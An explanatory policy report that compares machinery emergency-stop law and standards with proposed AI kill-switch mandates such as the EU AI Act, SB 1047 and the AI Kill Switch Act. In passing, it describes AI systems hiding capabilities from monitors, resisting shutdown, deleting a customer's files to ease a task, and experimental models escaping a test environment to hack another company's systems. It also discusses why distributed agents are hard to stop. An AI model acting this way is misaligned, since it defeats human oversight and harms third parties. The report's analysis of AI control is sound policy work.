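# Emergency stop rules in machinery law as a model for AI stop mandates

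## Emergency stops, machinery law and AI models

An emergency stop lets a person halt a hazardous machine with a single action, overriding whatever else the machine is doing. On a belt conveyor in a parcel depot, it is usually a red, mushroom-shaped button or a cord along the belt that workers can pull. European law has required emergency stops on most machines since the 1990s, and legislators now propose comparable duties for AI systems. In this report, a stop mandate is a legal duty to build, keep or use the ability to halt a system. The machine rules are the oldest large-scale example of such a mandate.

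The conveyor shows how an emergency stop works. A motor turns a steel drum at one end, and the drum pulls the belt. Where the belt meets the drum, it can drag in a hand or a sleeve. If that happens, a colleague can hit the emergency stop button. On a typical design, a small current flows through the button's closed contacts while the conveyor runs. Pressing the button forces the contacts apart and stops the current. A relay that depends on the current then releases, and heavy switches called contactors disconnect the motor from its supply. A spring then closes a brake that electricity had been holding open.

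The belt still travels a little after someone presses the button. The stopping distance is *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*), where *v* is the belt's speed, *t* is the time the electrical parts take to respond and *a* is the rate at which the brake slows the belt. With illustrative figures of 1 metre per second, 0.1 seconds and 2 metres per second squared, the belt travels 10 centimetres before the brake engages and 25 after, stopping within 0.6 seconds. At double the speed it travels 1.2 metres. The button therefore limits an injury that has begun, and how much depends on choices the designer made beforehand.

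An emergency stop must do more than bring the machine to a standstill. *A Guide to the EU Machinery Directive*, published by the US standards institute NIST about an earlier version of the law, lists the other requirements. The control must be visible and quick to reach. It must stop the dangerous process as fast as possible without creating a new danger. On a sloping conveyor, for example, the loaded belt must not run backwards once the motor stops holding it. Where necessary, the control must also trigger a protective movement, such as rollers parting to free a trapped hand. The stop command must stay in force until someone deliberately releases it, and releasing it must not restart the belt. If a second conveyor feeds the first and would pile parcels dangerously onto the stopped belt, the button must stop both.

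*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (EUR-Lex, 2023), the EU's new Machinery Regulation, gives the current legal definitions of several terms used here. A hazard is "a potential source of injury or damage to health", in this case the closing gap at the drum. Risk combines the probability of an injury with its severity, so the same gap presents a high risk beside a packing station and a low one behind a locked fence. A guard is a part that protects people by acting as a physical barrier, such as a mesh cover over the drum. "Control system" is an engineering term for the parts that take in signals from buttons, sensors or a program and turn them into commands to the motor and the brake.

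A safety function carries out a measure that removes or reduces a risk, and its failure could increase that risk. Stopping the belt when someone presses the red button is a safety function, but speeding it up to clear a backlog is not, although the same control cabinet may do both. The Regulation's list of safety components includes emergency stop devices and "software ensuring safety functions". Machinery law therefore already recognises software as part of the safety equipment, which is different from treating software as the thing that needs stopping.

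### The sequence of EU machinery laws

The first EU-wide machinery law was Directive 89/392/EEC, adopted in 1989. Directive 98/37/EC combined it and its amendments into one text in 1998. Manufacturers have had to follow the next version, Directive 2006/42/EC, since 2009, as the Irish standards body NSAI (2024) notes. Its successor is Regulation (EU) 2023/1230. A regulation binds manufacturers directly, whereas a directive requires each member state to pass national law to the same effect. All four laws set safety goals that a manufacturer must meet before selling a machine and leave most of the engineering to technical standards.

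The Regulation is due to apply from 20 January 2027, and the 2006 Directive lapses on the same day. Some documents, including the European Parliament's summary of the new law, *Regulation on machinery products* (2023), give the original date of 14 January, which a correction moved by six days in July 2023. In January 2026, several trade bodies used CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026) to ask for the cybersecurity requirements to be delayed until December 2027. The consolidated text of 29 May 2026 on EUR-Lex contains no such delay.

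Two packages of amendments have followed. The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force from 27 July 2026, changed how the Regulation will deal with AI in machines, but *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP, still gives 20 January 2027 as the start date after that change. The second package mostly concerns paperwork. The compromise text in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus IV* (2026) would put declarations of conformity online and let makers supply instructions digitally. It defers those changes, not the Regulation as a whole. According to Entrevue's *European Union*, Parliament approved the package on 24 November, with the Council's formal approval still to come. On this evidence, the January date still stands as of December 2026. Machines lawfully placed on the market under the old Directive before that date may stay on sale.

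### How a hosted AI model runs

When it is not running, a large AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a set of inactive files. They hold the model's weights, the numbers that training has adjusted until the model produces useful output, which may number in the hundreds of billions. At one byte each, 500 billion weights take up 500 gigabytes, and anyone with access can copy them like any other file.

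To run the model, a provider (the company that supplies it) loads the weights into the memory of specialised chips in a data centre. A model of this size is too big for a typical chip, so the provider splits each copy across several. A popular service runs many copies at once, often in different cities or countries, and a routing program sends each user's request to a copy with spare capacity. That copy breaks the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then calculates a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Each copy does this for many users at the same time. The next message in the same conversation may well go to a different copy in a different building, with the earlier exchange attached so that the new copy can continue it.

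Providers build these services to keep running. If a server fails, the router sends its traffic elsewhere and a management program commonly starts a replacement copy, with no human approval. This is right for a customer in the middle of a task, but it is nearly the opposite of how the conveyor works, where a stopped belt must stay stopped until a person decides to restart it.

An agent is a model that takes actions through software tools over many steps. The model only computes tokens. A separate program, which may run on the customer's own computer, sends it a goal and a list of available tools. The model's output names a tool and its inputs. The program then carries out the step, such as running code or sending an email, and returns the result to the model in the next request. This loop can repeat hundreds of times over several hours. The passwords and unfinished files are stored by the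 separate program or on other systems it can reach. An agent with enough access can start other agents, or schedule a job to run the next day on a computer the model's provider does not know about.

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy with no further connection to the developer.

### Where the hazard sits

On the conveyor, the source of injury is a belt moving over a drum, and the energy that drives it comes through one motor. Disconnect the motor, brake the shaft, and the belt stops drawing anything in. (Not every machine is this obliging. A furnace stays hot after the power goes off, and a raised load can still fall.)

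The same exercise works poorly for an agent that has started breaking into a company's network. The chips do the same kind of arithmetic for this agent as for many harmless requests, quite possibly in the same batch. The weights are no better a target, since other people use the same weights to make spreadsheets. The outside program is a better target. It holds the stolen password and keeps the loop going, so ending it ends that run. But a person or another agent can start a second instance elsewhere with one command. And the damage occurs on the victim's servers, which belong to neither the provider nor the customer. If the agent has already planted a malicious program there, that program can keep running without the model.

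A hosted model can still be stopped. When one company holds the only copies of the weights and every request passes through its routers, that company can refuse all requests, and every agent that depends on the model then stalls at its next step. Cutting the power to a data centre also stops whatever is running in it. But these stops are either much wider than the hazard or narrower than it. Pressing the red button interrupts the depot's parcel handling for a few minutes. Refusing every request takes the model away from all its users because of one of them, and still leaves the planted program running. A hosted model has no component like the motor, which can be halted to remove the danger without stopping much else.

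Machinery law does not cover this case anyway. Under the Regulation, as published on EUR-Lex, machinery is normally an assembly with a drive system and linked parts, "at least one of which moves". The Regulation excludes information technology equipment that falls under the EU's directives on low-voltage or radio equipment, so a server covered by those directives does not qualify, even though its cooling fans move. An agent that emptied a pension fund would also present no hazard as the Regulation defines it, because it would not directly injure anyone's health. The Regulation does cover AI that performs a safety function inside a machine, such as EUROGIP's example of a vision system that detects people. A hosted model outside any machine is left to other laws, such as the EU AI Act, whose duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 and August 2028, according to Legal 500's *The EU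 AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

### The question for stop mandates

Machinery law changed how manufacturers build machines. A new conveyor comes with stop buttons, the circuit behind them and a suitable brake, without the buyer having to ask. Which features of the law produced that effect, and do they exist for software?

Under the Regulation's general principles, a manufacturer must determine a machine's limits before designing it, including reasonably foreseeable misuse, then identify the hazards and estimate the risks. A conveyor's limits are largely set by its floor plan, but a hosted model's limits change whenever a customer connects another tool. The manufacturer must then eliminate hazards where possible, protect people against those that remain, and warn them about the rest, in that order. A warning label cannot replace a guard that the manufacturer could have fitted.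 Because this order concerns design rather than a particular kind of hardware, it might transfer to software rather well, provided that someone can say what eliminating the hazard would mean for a general-purpose model.

Testing looks harder to apply to AI models. Machinery must be designed so that users can test its safety functions where applicable, and anyone can test a conveyor's emergency stop by starting the belt, pressing the button and watching whether the belt stops. A provider can rehearse shutting down a model, but a full rehearsal interrupts service for every customer, and a partial one does not show whether the remaining copies, and the agents already running on other people's systems, would also have stopped.

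The law's treatment of linked equipment is a more hopeful precedent. Machines arranged and controlled to work as an integral whole count as one machine, and the risk assessment has to cover the interactions between them. Regulators have therefore already dealt with hazards that no single motor causes. The precedent is limited, though, because a production line stands in one factory and its builder can count the motors.

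Stop buttons are cheap and machines are physically easy to stop, so good manufacturers might have fitted the buttons without a law. If so, the mandate mainly brought careless manufacturers up to an existing standard. A similar mandate for AI would lack such a standard, because there is no agreed design yet for stopping a widely distributed model. A provider could then comply by writing a shutdown procedure that no one has tested. If machinery law instead worked by making manufacturers assess hazards and choose safeguards before sale, legislators can impose that duty on software too, and the lack of an agreed way to stop a model matters less.

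## What AI stop laws and bills require

The EU AI Act became law in 2024, but its requirement to fit a stop does not apply until December 2027. The American stop mandates are still proposals, apart from one that California's governor vetoed. The table compares the four most detailed texts. They differ most in whether a company must show before an emergency that its stop works.

| Text | Status | Who decides on a stop | Proof before an emergency | Highest fine |
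|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | Law, but the duty starts in December 2027 or August 2028 | The person overseeing the system | Technical file and conformity assessment | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | The developer | Written protocol and a yearly outside audit | 10% of the computing cost of training, 30% for repeat violations |
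| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee as of August 2026 | The developer, or Homeland Security by order | None in the bill itself | $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order |
| California's *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* | Recommendations of November 2026 | The developer, or the state by order | A demonstrated ability to shut down | No figure announced |

### The stop button in the EU AI Act

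Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Under paragraph 4(e), a provider must supply such a system in a form that lets the person overseeing it use a "stop" button or a similar procedure to bring it "to a halt in a safe state". For example, if an employer uses AI to rank job applicants and a recruiter overseeing the system notices that it is rejecting everyone over fifty, the recruiter must be able to halt the ranking. In a safe state, the remaining applications might wait for a human reader and no rejection letters would go out.

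Of all the AI rules, this one most resembles the emergency stop on a conveyor, because it lets one person on the spot stop the system without asking anyone. But it is much less specific than the machinery rules. The Act sets no stopping time, does not define a safe state, and only requires the provider to equip the overseer "as appropriate and proportionate". To show compliance, the provider must prepare a technical file that covers the oversight measures and complete a conformity assessment before sale. The makers of most hiring systems may carry out that assessment themselves. Article 99 sets the maximum fine at the higher of the two amounts in the table, or the lower one for small firms.

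The duty starts on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, in fields such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. It starts on 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they form part of a regulated product such as a lift. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these dates from August 2026 and August 2027. It also allows the European Commission to narrow the duty by limiting Article 14, among other articles, where a product's own safety law protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to work out the details. For AI in machinery, the Omnibus moved the duties into machinery law.

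The EU AI Act requires a stop for a high-risk system such as a hiring tool, but not for the general-purpose chatbot model the tool runs on. A large general-purpose model is not classed as high-risk merely because it is powerful. Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall such a model, and it can fine a provider that refuses.

### California's vetoed bill

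California's SB 1047 dealt with the models that Article 14 leaves out. It applied mainly to models whose training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost over $100 million. Before training began, the developer had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant ending the training run and stopping all copies and modified versions of the model that the developer controlled. The definition did not cover copies that others had downloaded. Companies that rent out large computing clusters also had to be able to cut off a customer's model.

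The developer would have decided when to shut down, but it would have had to set out the conditions in advance in a safety protocol. Fines would have applied where a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. At the $100 million threshold, a first violation could have cost $10 million.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by size and ignored where people used them. He argued that this could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous. Two years later, after a series of incidents with rogue AI, he ordered state agencies to write new safety plans that revived parts of the bill, as CalMatters reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

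### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would go further than SB 1047 by letting the federal government order a stop. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House as H.R. 9917 on 23 July. It covers a company that runs an AI system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from it in the previous calendar year. The computing power used to develop the system must also have cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. The Department of Homeland Security would have to update these definitions within 90 days of enactment and then every year, so the thresholds could soon change.

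The bill would require each covered company to keep the technical ability to stop inference (running the model to produce output), cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. Suspending one account is the most useful for a hosted model, because it leaves everyone else's service running. A press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), adds that developers must be able to throttle (slow down) their systems, but the bill's text only requires Homeland Security to consider mandating throttling, along with other graduated steps such as disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version of the model.

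Homeland Security could order a stop if it determined, after consulting the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. They also include a system hiding a capability from a monitor, interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Pursuing an unintended goal counts even if it causes no damage, so an agent that deleted a customer's test files to make its own task easier might qualify. The government's response would still have to be proportionate.

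The bill sets many deadlines but none for completing the stop. After an order, the company must "as soon as practicable" preserve the model's weights and activity records, notify users where it can, and confirm that it has complied. It may petition Homeland Security within 48 hours to reconsider, but this does not suspend the order. If the department does not answer within five days, the petition counts as refused. A federal appeals court can also review the order. The bill has no rule for lifting an order once the danger has passed.

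The bill also does not require a company to test its stop in advance, although Homeland Security might add such a duty by rule. Officials would verify compliance only after an order, through audits, records or an inspection. For a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, or about $137 million a day, the maximum fines come to roughly 1.5% of revenue for ordinary violations and 15% for defying an order. A violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of its discovery. Read literally, this exception would excuse a company whose shutdown failed in a real emergency, if it repaired the mechanism within that time.

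The bill may not cover even the best-known incident of the summer. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* reports that OpenAI disclosed in July that experimental models had left a test environment and hacked into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the break-in was part of a test. Homeland Security could reply that the test ended when the models reached another company's live systems. The bill also has a revenue threshold, which OpenAI would presumably meet through the models it already sells, but a laboratory that had not yet sold anything would be exempt, however capable its model.

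The AI Kill Switch Act was in committee in late August, according to PolicyRisk's page tracking the bill. It will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

### Other federal bills and an improvised stop

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch, which the company would control, as Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection blocks. Rand Paul objected, so the Senate never voted on the bill's merits. Paul wanted a committee to study the risks first, and he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. In the remarks Anews reports, Kennedy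 did not mention a size threshold that could exempt such software, or a deadline, test or fine. He concedes that the bill is imperfect but thinks it necessary, according to The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*.

Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced a House bill with the same name on 24 September, as ITPro notes in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. Another House proposal, the Frontier Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Because the power would cover development, it could apply to a model before anyone sells it. A company that disobeyed would face civil or criminal penalties. The Stop Rogue AI Act, also before the House, would have NIST develop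 guidelines for tracking and controlling agents.

The federal government has already caused a shutdown without any of these bills. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control law to order Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at scale, so it took the models offline worldwide. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's conclusion that the government has enormous power over such models but no coherent rules for using it. The episode also shows that a large provider can stop a hosted model without a stop mandate. A duty to suspend selected accounts would not have helped Anthropic keep the models online for other users, because it did not know which accounts belonged to foreign nationals.

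### California's 2026 recommendations

Governor Newsom's order of September 2026 led to *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which California's Government Operations Agency wrote in consultation with four outside experts and the state's emergency office. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the report recommends that developers of large AI systems demonstrate that they can shut down their models in an emergency. The governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), calls for "verified" shutdown protocols and for independent testing during training, development and deployment. A written procedure alone would presumably not be enough. How strict the recommendation is would depend on whether a partial rehearsal counts as a demonstration.

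California officials could order an immediate stop if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which cites the Anadolu news agency. They could act before an incident, whereas Homeland Security would have to wait for one under the Kill Switch Act. CalMatters describes the power as intended for cases where a company refuses to act.

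The order would take effect at once, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and lift the order when the immediate danger has passed. The state's Office of Emergency Services would then investigate and update its safety guidance. Companies would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days now. The Kill Switch Act also allows 15 days. Another proposal would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

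None of this is law. Legislators can propose bills from 7 December 2026, and Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to sign or veto them.

### Whether a mandate would improve AI controls

Lieu argues, as quoted in Reason, that because AI has moved from answering questions to taking actions, companies need working kill switches and the government needs a clear process for ordering a shutdown. There is also a practical reason to impose the duty early, because some controls are hard to add later. A developer can end one agent's run if it routes every agent's actions through its own servers, but it cannot easily switch to that design once customers run thousands of agents from their own computers. SB 1047 imposed the duty before training, and the EU AI Act imposes it before sale. The Kill Switch Act would lose much of the benefit of acting early, because it would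 cover a company only after a year in which the system has earned $500 million.

Some evidence suggests that organisations do not build stops unprompted. ITPro cites a July report by the software company Kiteworks, which surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals. Kiteworks had forecast that 60% of organisations would lack a tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, but the survey found that 79% did. However, Kiteworks sells security products. Its respondents also work for organisations that use AI, most of which would fall outside the Kill Switch Act, so the survey is better evidence for a duty on users than for this bill.

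Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expects a mandate to weaken safety. He told Reason that companies tend to meet a legal minimum and stop there, which would create "a sort of false baseline of safety" and end competition to do better. His main example does not directly support this prediction, because he argues that American drone rules held back commercial deliveries, not that drone makers did only the minimum. His worry does apply to the Kill Switch Act, because a company could comply with a mechanism that nobody has tried. California's demonstration requirement would partly address this, since the minimum would be a stop that had worked at least once.

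Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, is more hopeful. He told ITPro that a kill switch would not make AI secure by itself, but that customers could rely on controls they can verify rather than a vendor's claims. That benefit also depends on someone testing the switch.

Thierer also doubts that officials could use the power fast enough against a cyber intrusion, and he fears that they would abuse it, particularly over a technology that carries speech. Congress considered a similar emergency power over the internet in 2010 and abandoned it, partly for fear of government control over speech. The Kill Switch Act provides for court review and a report to Congress, but both come after the order has taken effect.

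An opinion piece in CyberScoop argues that mandatory controls could introduce weaknesses, as with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption chip whose keys the US government would have held. It recommends mandatory adversarial testing, stronger security rules and clear liability instead. The comparison is loose, because the Kill Switch Act directs the company to act and gives officials no direct access to the system. Still, a command that can shut off a model for every user would attract attackers, and the bill does not require the company to protect that command.

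Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that it remains unclear who would trigger these switches, what they would shut off and when their use would be justified. The proposals give conflicting answers to the first question. Kennedy would leave the decision to companies, while Lieu and California's report would let governments overrule them. The other two questions are harder. Under the Kill Switch Act, an agent's unintended goal could justify an order even if the agent had harmed nobody, while the Hugging Face break-in might not. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI already runs on phones, laptops and data-centre networks, and that someone would have to find all of it before shutting it off. SB 1047 avoided that problem by limiting the duty to copies the developer controlled, which made the duty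 achievable but left every other copy uncovered.

The Kill Switch Act leaves the technical details of shutting down a model to Homeland Security, which would have to publish voluntary standards within 180 days of enactment. The binding rule is due after 90 days, so companies could be subject to it for three months before they saw the standards. The bill also attaches no presumption of conformity to the standards, so a developer could follow them completely and still not know whether it had complied with the rule.

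## How technical standards turned the legal duty into a design

The emergency stop clause in EU machinery law describes what the stop must achieve but does not mention a red button. An international standard, ISO 13850, specifies the button's colour, latch and placement. Manufacturers follow it although no law obliges them to.

### The clause in the law

Section 1.2.4.3 of Annex III to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) requires a machine to have one or more emergency stop devices so that people can avert "actual or impending danger". The control must be visible, the stop must be fast, and the command must last until someone releases it. The function must work at all times and in every operating mode, and it must back up other safeguards, not replace them. The clause does not specify a colour, shape, number of buttons or stopping time. A conveyor maker who read only the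 law would know that the control had to be easy to find, but would have to guess what an inspector would accept.

The clause in the 2006 Directive is almost the same as the one in the Regulation. The European Commission's *Emergency Stop Devices* (2015), a guidance note on the older clause, mentions two exceptions, as well as the requirements for a visible, quickly accessible control and constant availability. The Regulation keeps all of these. The main change is that the new clause also covers "related products", such as attachments that change what a machine does.

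The Regulation changed a neighbouring provision more. Under the European Union's *Directive 2006/42/EC* (2006), the maker had to supply the special equipment that users needed to adjust, maintain and use the machine safely. The Regulation adds testing to that list and requires the maker to describe the test procedure where appropriate. The buyer of a new conveyor may therefore receive instructions for testing its emergency stop.

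### From the clause to the button

EN 418, a European standard for emergency stops, came out in 1992, three years after the first machinery directive. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) based its own standard on EN 418. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (1996), the first edition of ISO 13850, already contained most features of today's emergency stop button. The table matches the law's aims to the standard's rules, as they would apply to the parcel conveyor.

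| Aim in the law | Rule in ISO 13850 | On the conveyor |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to identify and see | Red control, on a yellow background where practicable | Red button on a yellow plate, perhaps flags on the pull cord |
| Quick to reach | A device at each operator's station and wherever else people need one | A button at each packing station and a cord along the belt |
| Command lasts until someone overrides it | Mechanical latch and manual reset | The button stays down until someone twists or pulls it |
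| No latching without a stop command | Contacts that open through the push itself | A button that stays down has also cut the current |
| Available at all times | Priority over all other functions in every mode | The button works during cleaning as well as normal running |

An electrical surge can weld a switch's contacts together, and a spring may then be too weak to part them. The button would look pressed while the belt kept running. The 1996 edition therefore requires the button's movement to separate the contacts through rigid parts, without relying on a spring. If the device fails anyway, giving the stop command takes priority over latching.

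Pulling a broken cord may not stop the machine. The 1996 edition requires the machine to stop automatically if a cord snaps or comes loose. It allows for exceptional places, such as open-cast mines, where designers may need a different solution.

Some of the rules go beyond the legal clause. All three editions of ISO 13850 define an emergency stop as a function that a person starts with a single action, which rules out a confirmation step. The second edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery — Emergency stop* (2006), added that operators must be able to decide to press the button without considering the effects, so the designer has to consider them beforehand. For example, a grinding machine may hold a steel part in place with a magnet, and cutting all the power could send the part flying. If the designer keeps the magnet on during an emergency stop, the operator does not need to know about this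 danger.

This rule is hard to apply to a hosted AI model. Taking the whole model offline interrupts every customer, so a careful person will hesitate. The AI Kill Switch Act's consultation and proportionality requirements would make some hesitation compulsory. A stop that ended one agent's run and left its files intact could meet the rule more easily.

The 2006 edition also required the function to be "available and operational at all times", whereas the first edition had only required it to override other functions in every operating mode. Six months earlier, legislators had adopted the 2006 Directive, which also required constant availability.

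Those words ruled out the flap stop, a yellow flap with a red mushroom button that covers the ordinary start and stop buttons of a small machine such as a bench drill. Pressing the red button pushes the flap against the stop button underneath. But a user can leave the flap open, and then the red button is no longer in front of the stop button. The Commission's note concludes that a flap stop cannot provide the emergency stop that the law requires. The note also excludes pressure mats, light curtains and laser scanners, which are protective devices. A machine that has them still needs an emergency stop.

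A collar around the button guards against accidental presses from knocks and debris on a building site, but a full collar also makes the button harder to hit. When a Commission working group approved the note in November 2014, the relevant standards did not explain which collars were acceptable. The note rejected full collars in principle but allowed a maker to show by testing that a particular one was suitable. The third edition of the standard, ISO's *Safety of machinery — Emergency stop function* (2015), dealt with the problem by defining protective shrouds and including a clause on preventing unintended operation.

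The third edition also defines the "span of control", the section of machinery that a given button stops. In a depot with ten conveyors, the designer must decide in advance whether a button stops one belt or all ten. ISO's members reviewed the third edition, ISO (2015), in December 2020 and left it unchanged, and it was still the published edition in mid-2026.

### Why manufacturers follow a voluntary standard

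Machinery standards come in three types. Type A standards set out basic concepts for all machines, such as how to assess risk. Type B standards, including ISO 13850, deal with one aspect of safety, such as noise, or one kind of safeguard. Type C standards cover a particular kind of machine, and they take precedence where they differ from the others. A committee writing a type C standard for belt conveyors can therefore refer to ISO 13850 for the emergency stop buttons, depart from it where belts need something different, and spend its time on hazards particular to belts.

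A product built to a harmonised standard has a presumption of conformity, the legal assumption that it meets the requirements the standard covers. An annex to the European edition of ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), explains how this works. The Commission asked the European standards body CEN for a standard that offered a way to meet section 1.2.4.3. Once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal and at least one member state has adopted it, authorities must presume that a machine following its binding clauses meets that section. An authority that disagrees must show what is wrong with the machine.

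The presumption of conformity covers only the legal requirements that ISO 13850 addresses. The standard does not deal with braking, so a conveyor maker could follow it exactly and still break the law if the belt took too long to stop. The annex linking the standard to EU law also refers to the 2006 Machinery Directive, so a presumption under the 2023 Machinery Regulation is likely to depend on a new citation in the Official Journal.

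A manufacturer may choose another design, but must show that it meets the clause without relying on the standard. A purple lever might be easy to see and quick to reach, but its maker would have to persuade inspectors of that, and probably customers too. A red button costs little and needs no such argument. The standard also makes it easier to sell the same design abroad, because national standards bodies in 33 countries had to adopt the 2015 text by May 2016 and withdraw any conflicting standards.

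The Regulation requires an outside body to assess the categories of machine listed in Part A of Annex I. A category belongs there if the Commission finds that it presents a serious inherent risk and if no harmonised standards or equivalent official specifications cover the relevant requirements. Uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology has the same effect as missing standards. AI stop mandates could borrow this rule. Until a standard for stopping AI models exists, a developer would need an outside assessment instead of simply declaring that its own design worked.

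### Machines on which a stop would not help

The clause exempts hand-held and hand-guided machines, whose users usually have the ordinary controls in their hands. It also exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, either because it would not stop the machine sooner or because it would not allow the special measures that the danger calls for. For example, if a small machine's ordinary off switch is within easy reach and stops it in half a second, an emergency stop that takes just as long does not make the machine safer. The manufacturer still has to remove the hazard or protect people from it by other means.

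For an AI system, the same test would compare the harm that follows a stop command with the harm that would occur without one. The answer depends on what counts as the hazard. A bank's credit-scoring system may decide each application in under a second, too fast for a stop to help a single applicant. But if the system has started rejecting everyone from one district, stopping it protects later applicants, so the bank should not be able to claim the exemption.

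Special measures matter when an agent has planted a malicious program, because the program keeps running after the model stops. A stop command that also cancelled the agent's passwords and alerted the company whose servers the agent had entered would help people deal with the danger. A provider that could build such a command should not escape the duty just because a simpler one would fail.

A stop mandate is harder to apply to openly published weights. Once thousands of people have copies, the developer can truthfully claim that its own stop button would barely reduce the risk. A mandate that accepted this claim would exempt the systems that are hardest to stop, and might give developers a reason to publish their weights. Machinery law partly avoids this problem by requiring manufacturers to assess risks during design. An AI law could likewise apply the test before release, while the developer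 still controls every copy, and require other safeguards from any developer that claims the exemption.

### Why the duty shaped machines

ISO 13850 can cover most machines in a few pages because they share a hazard. A conveyor, a lathe and a hydraulic press can all injure people through powered moving parts, and the standard applies whatever the energy source. The result of a stop is also easy to check, because an inspector can see whether a belt is still moving and time how long it takes to stop.

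Manufacturers can also buy much of the emergency stop system ready-made. IEC 60947-5-5 covers latching emergency stop buttons, so a conveyor maker can choose one from a catalogue without expertise in contact design. Makers can buy the logic behind the button too. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2021)202* (2021), part of the proposal that became the Regulation, lists logic units for safety functions among the safety components.

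A manufacturer may not put a machine on the EU market unless it meets the essential requirements. If it does, national governments may not block its sale on grounds that the Regulation covers. A company can treat a modest fine as a business expense, but losing access to the whole EU market is much harder to absorb.

There is only modest evidence that the legal duty itself changed designs. The clearest case is the flap stop, because the legal wording excluded a product that people were using. Even then, the official response was slow. The Commission's note uses a picture of the flap stop from a 2005 Danish document, but the working group didn't approve the note until nine years later.

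Making conformity a condition of sale would probably have achieved less without a shared hazard, a visible end state and parts to buy. Each manufacturer would have had to explain why its own stop was good enough, and inspectors would have had to judge each explanation separately. High-risk AI systems are close to that position now. The EU AI Act also makes conformity a condition of sale, but a hiring tool and a medical device can harm people in very different ways, and the Act does not define the safe state that a stop must reach. No harmonised standard yet specifies a software component comparable to the red button.

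### AI Act standards by late 2026

The EU AI Act uses the same method as machinery law. According to the European Commission's request for AI standards, high-risk systems that follow harmonised standards are presumed to conform with Articles 9 to 15, as far as the standards cover those articles. These include Article 14, which contains the stop button provision. CEN and its electrical counterpart, CENELEC, are writing the standards.

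The first standard to appear was EN 18286, which sets requirements for AI providers' quality management systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July, and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions. The Estonian standards body EVS links it especially to Article 17, which covers providers' quality management. The standard does not give providers a design for a stop, though good management may well lead to better products. For now, the only presumption of conformity available concerns the provider's procedures, which gives some support to the fear that a stop mandate would mainly produce paperwork.

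The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229:2025* (2025), a project page from the Serbian standards body, describes an earlier plan to cover logging, transparency and human oversight in one document, but the committee later split the work. DIN, the German standards body, published the oversight draft as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August and took public comments until 7 October.

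The draft's contents list is closer to machinery standards than Article 14 is. It includes a "reaction timeframe", which resembles a stopping time, and a "safe state transition", which resembles bringing the belt to rest. Another heading, "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", may correspond to the machinery exemption. Such an exemption would be reasonable for the credit-scoring system's individual decisions, but risky if a provider could use it to avoid building any stop.

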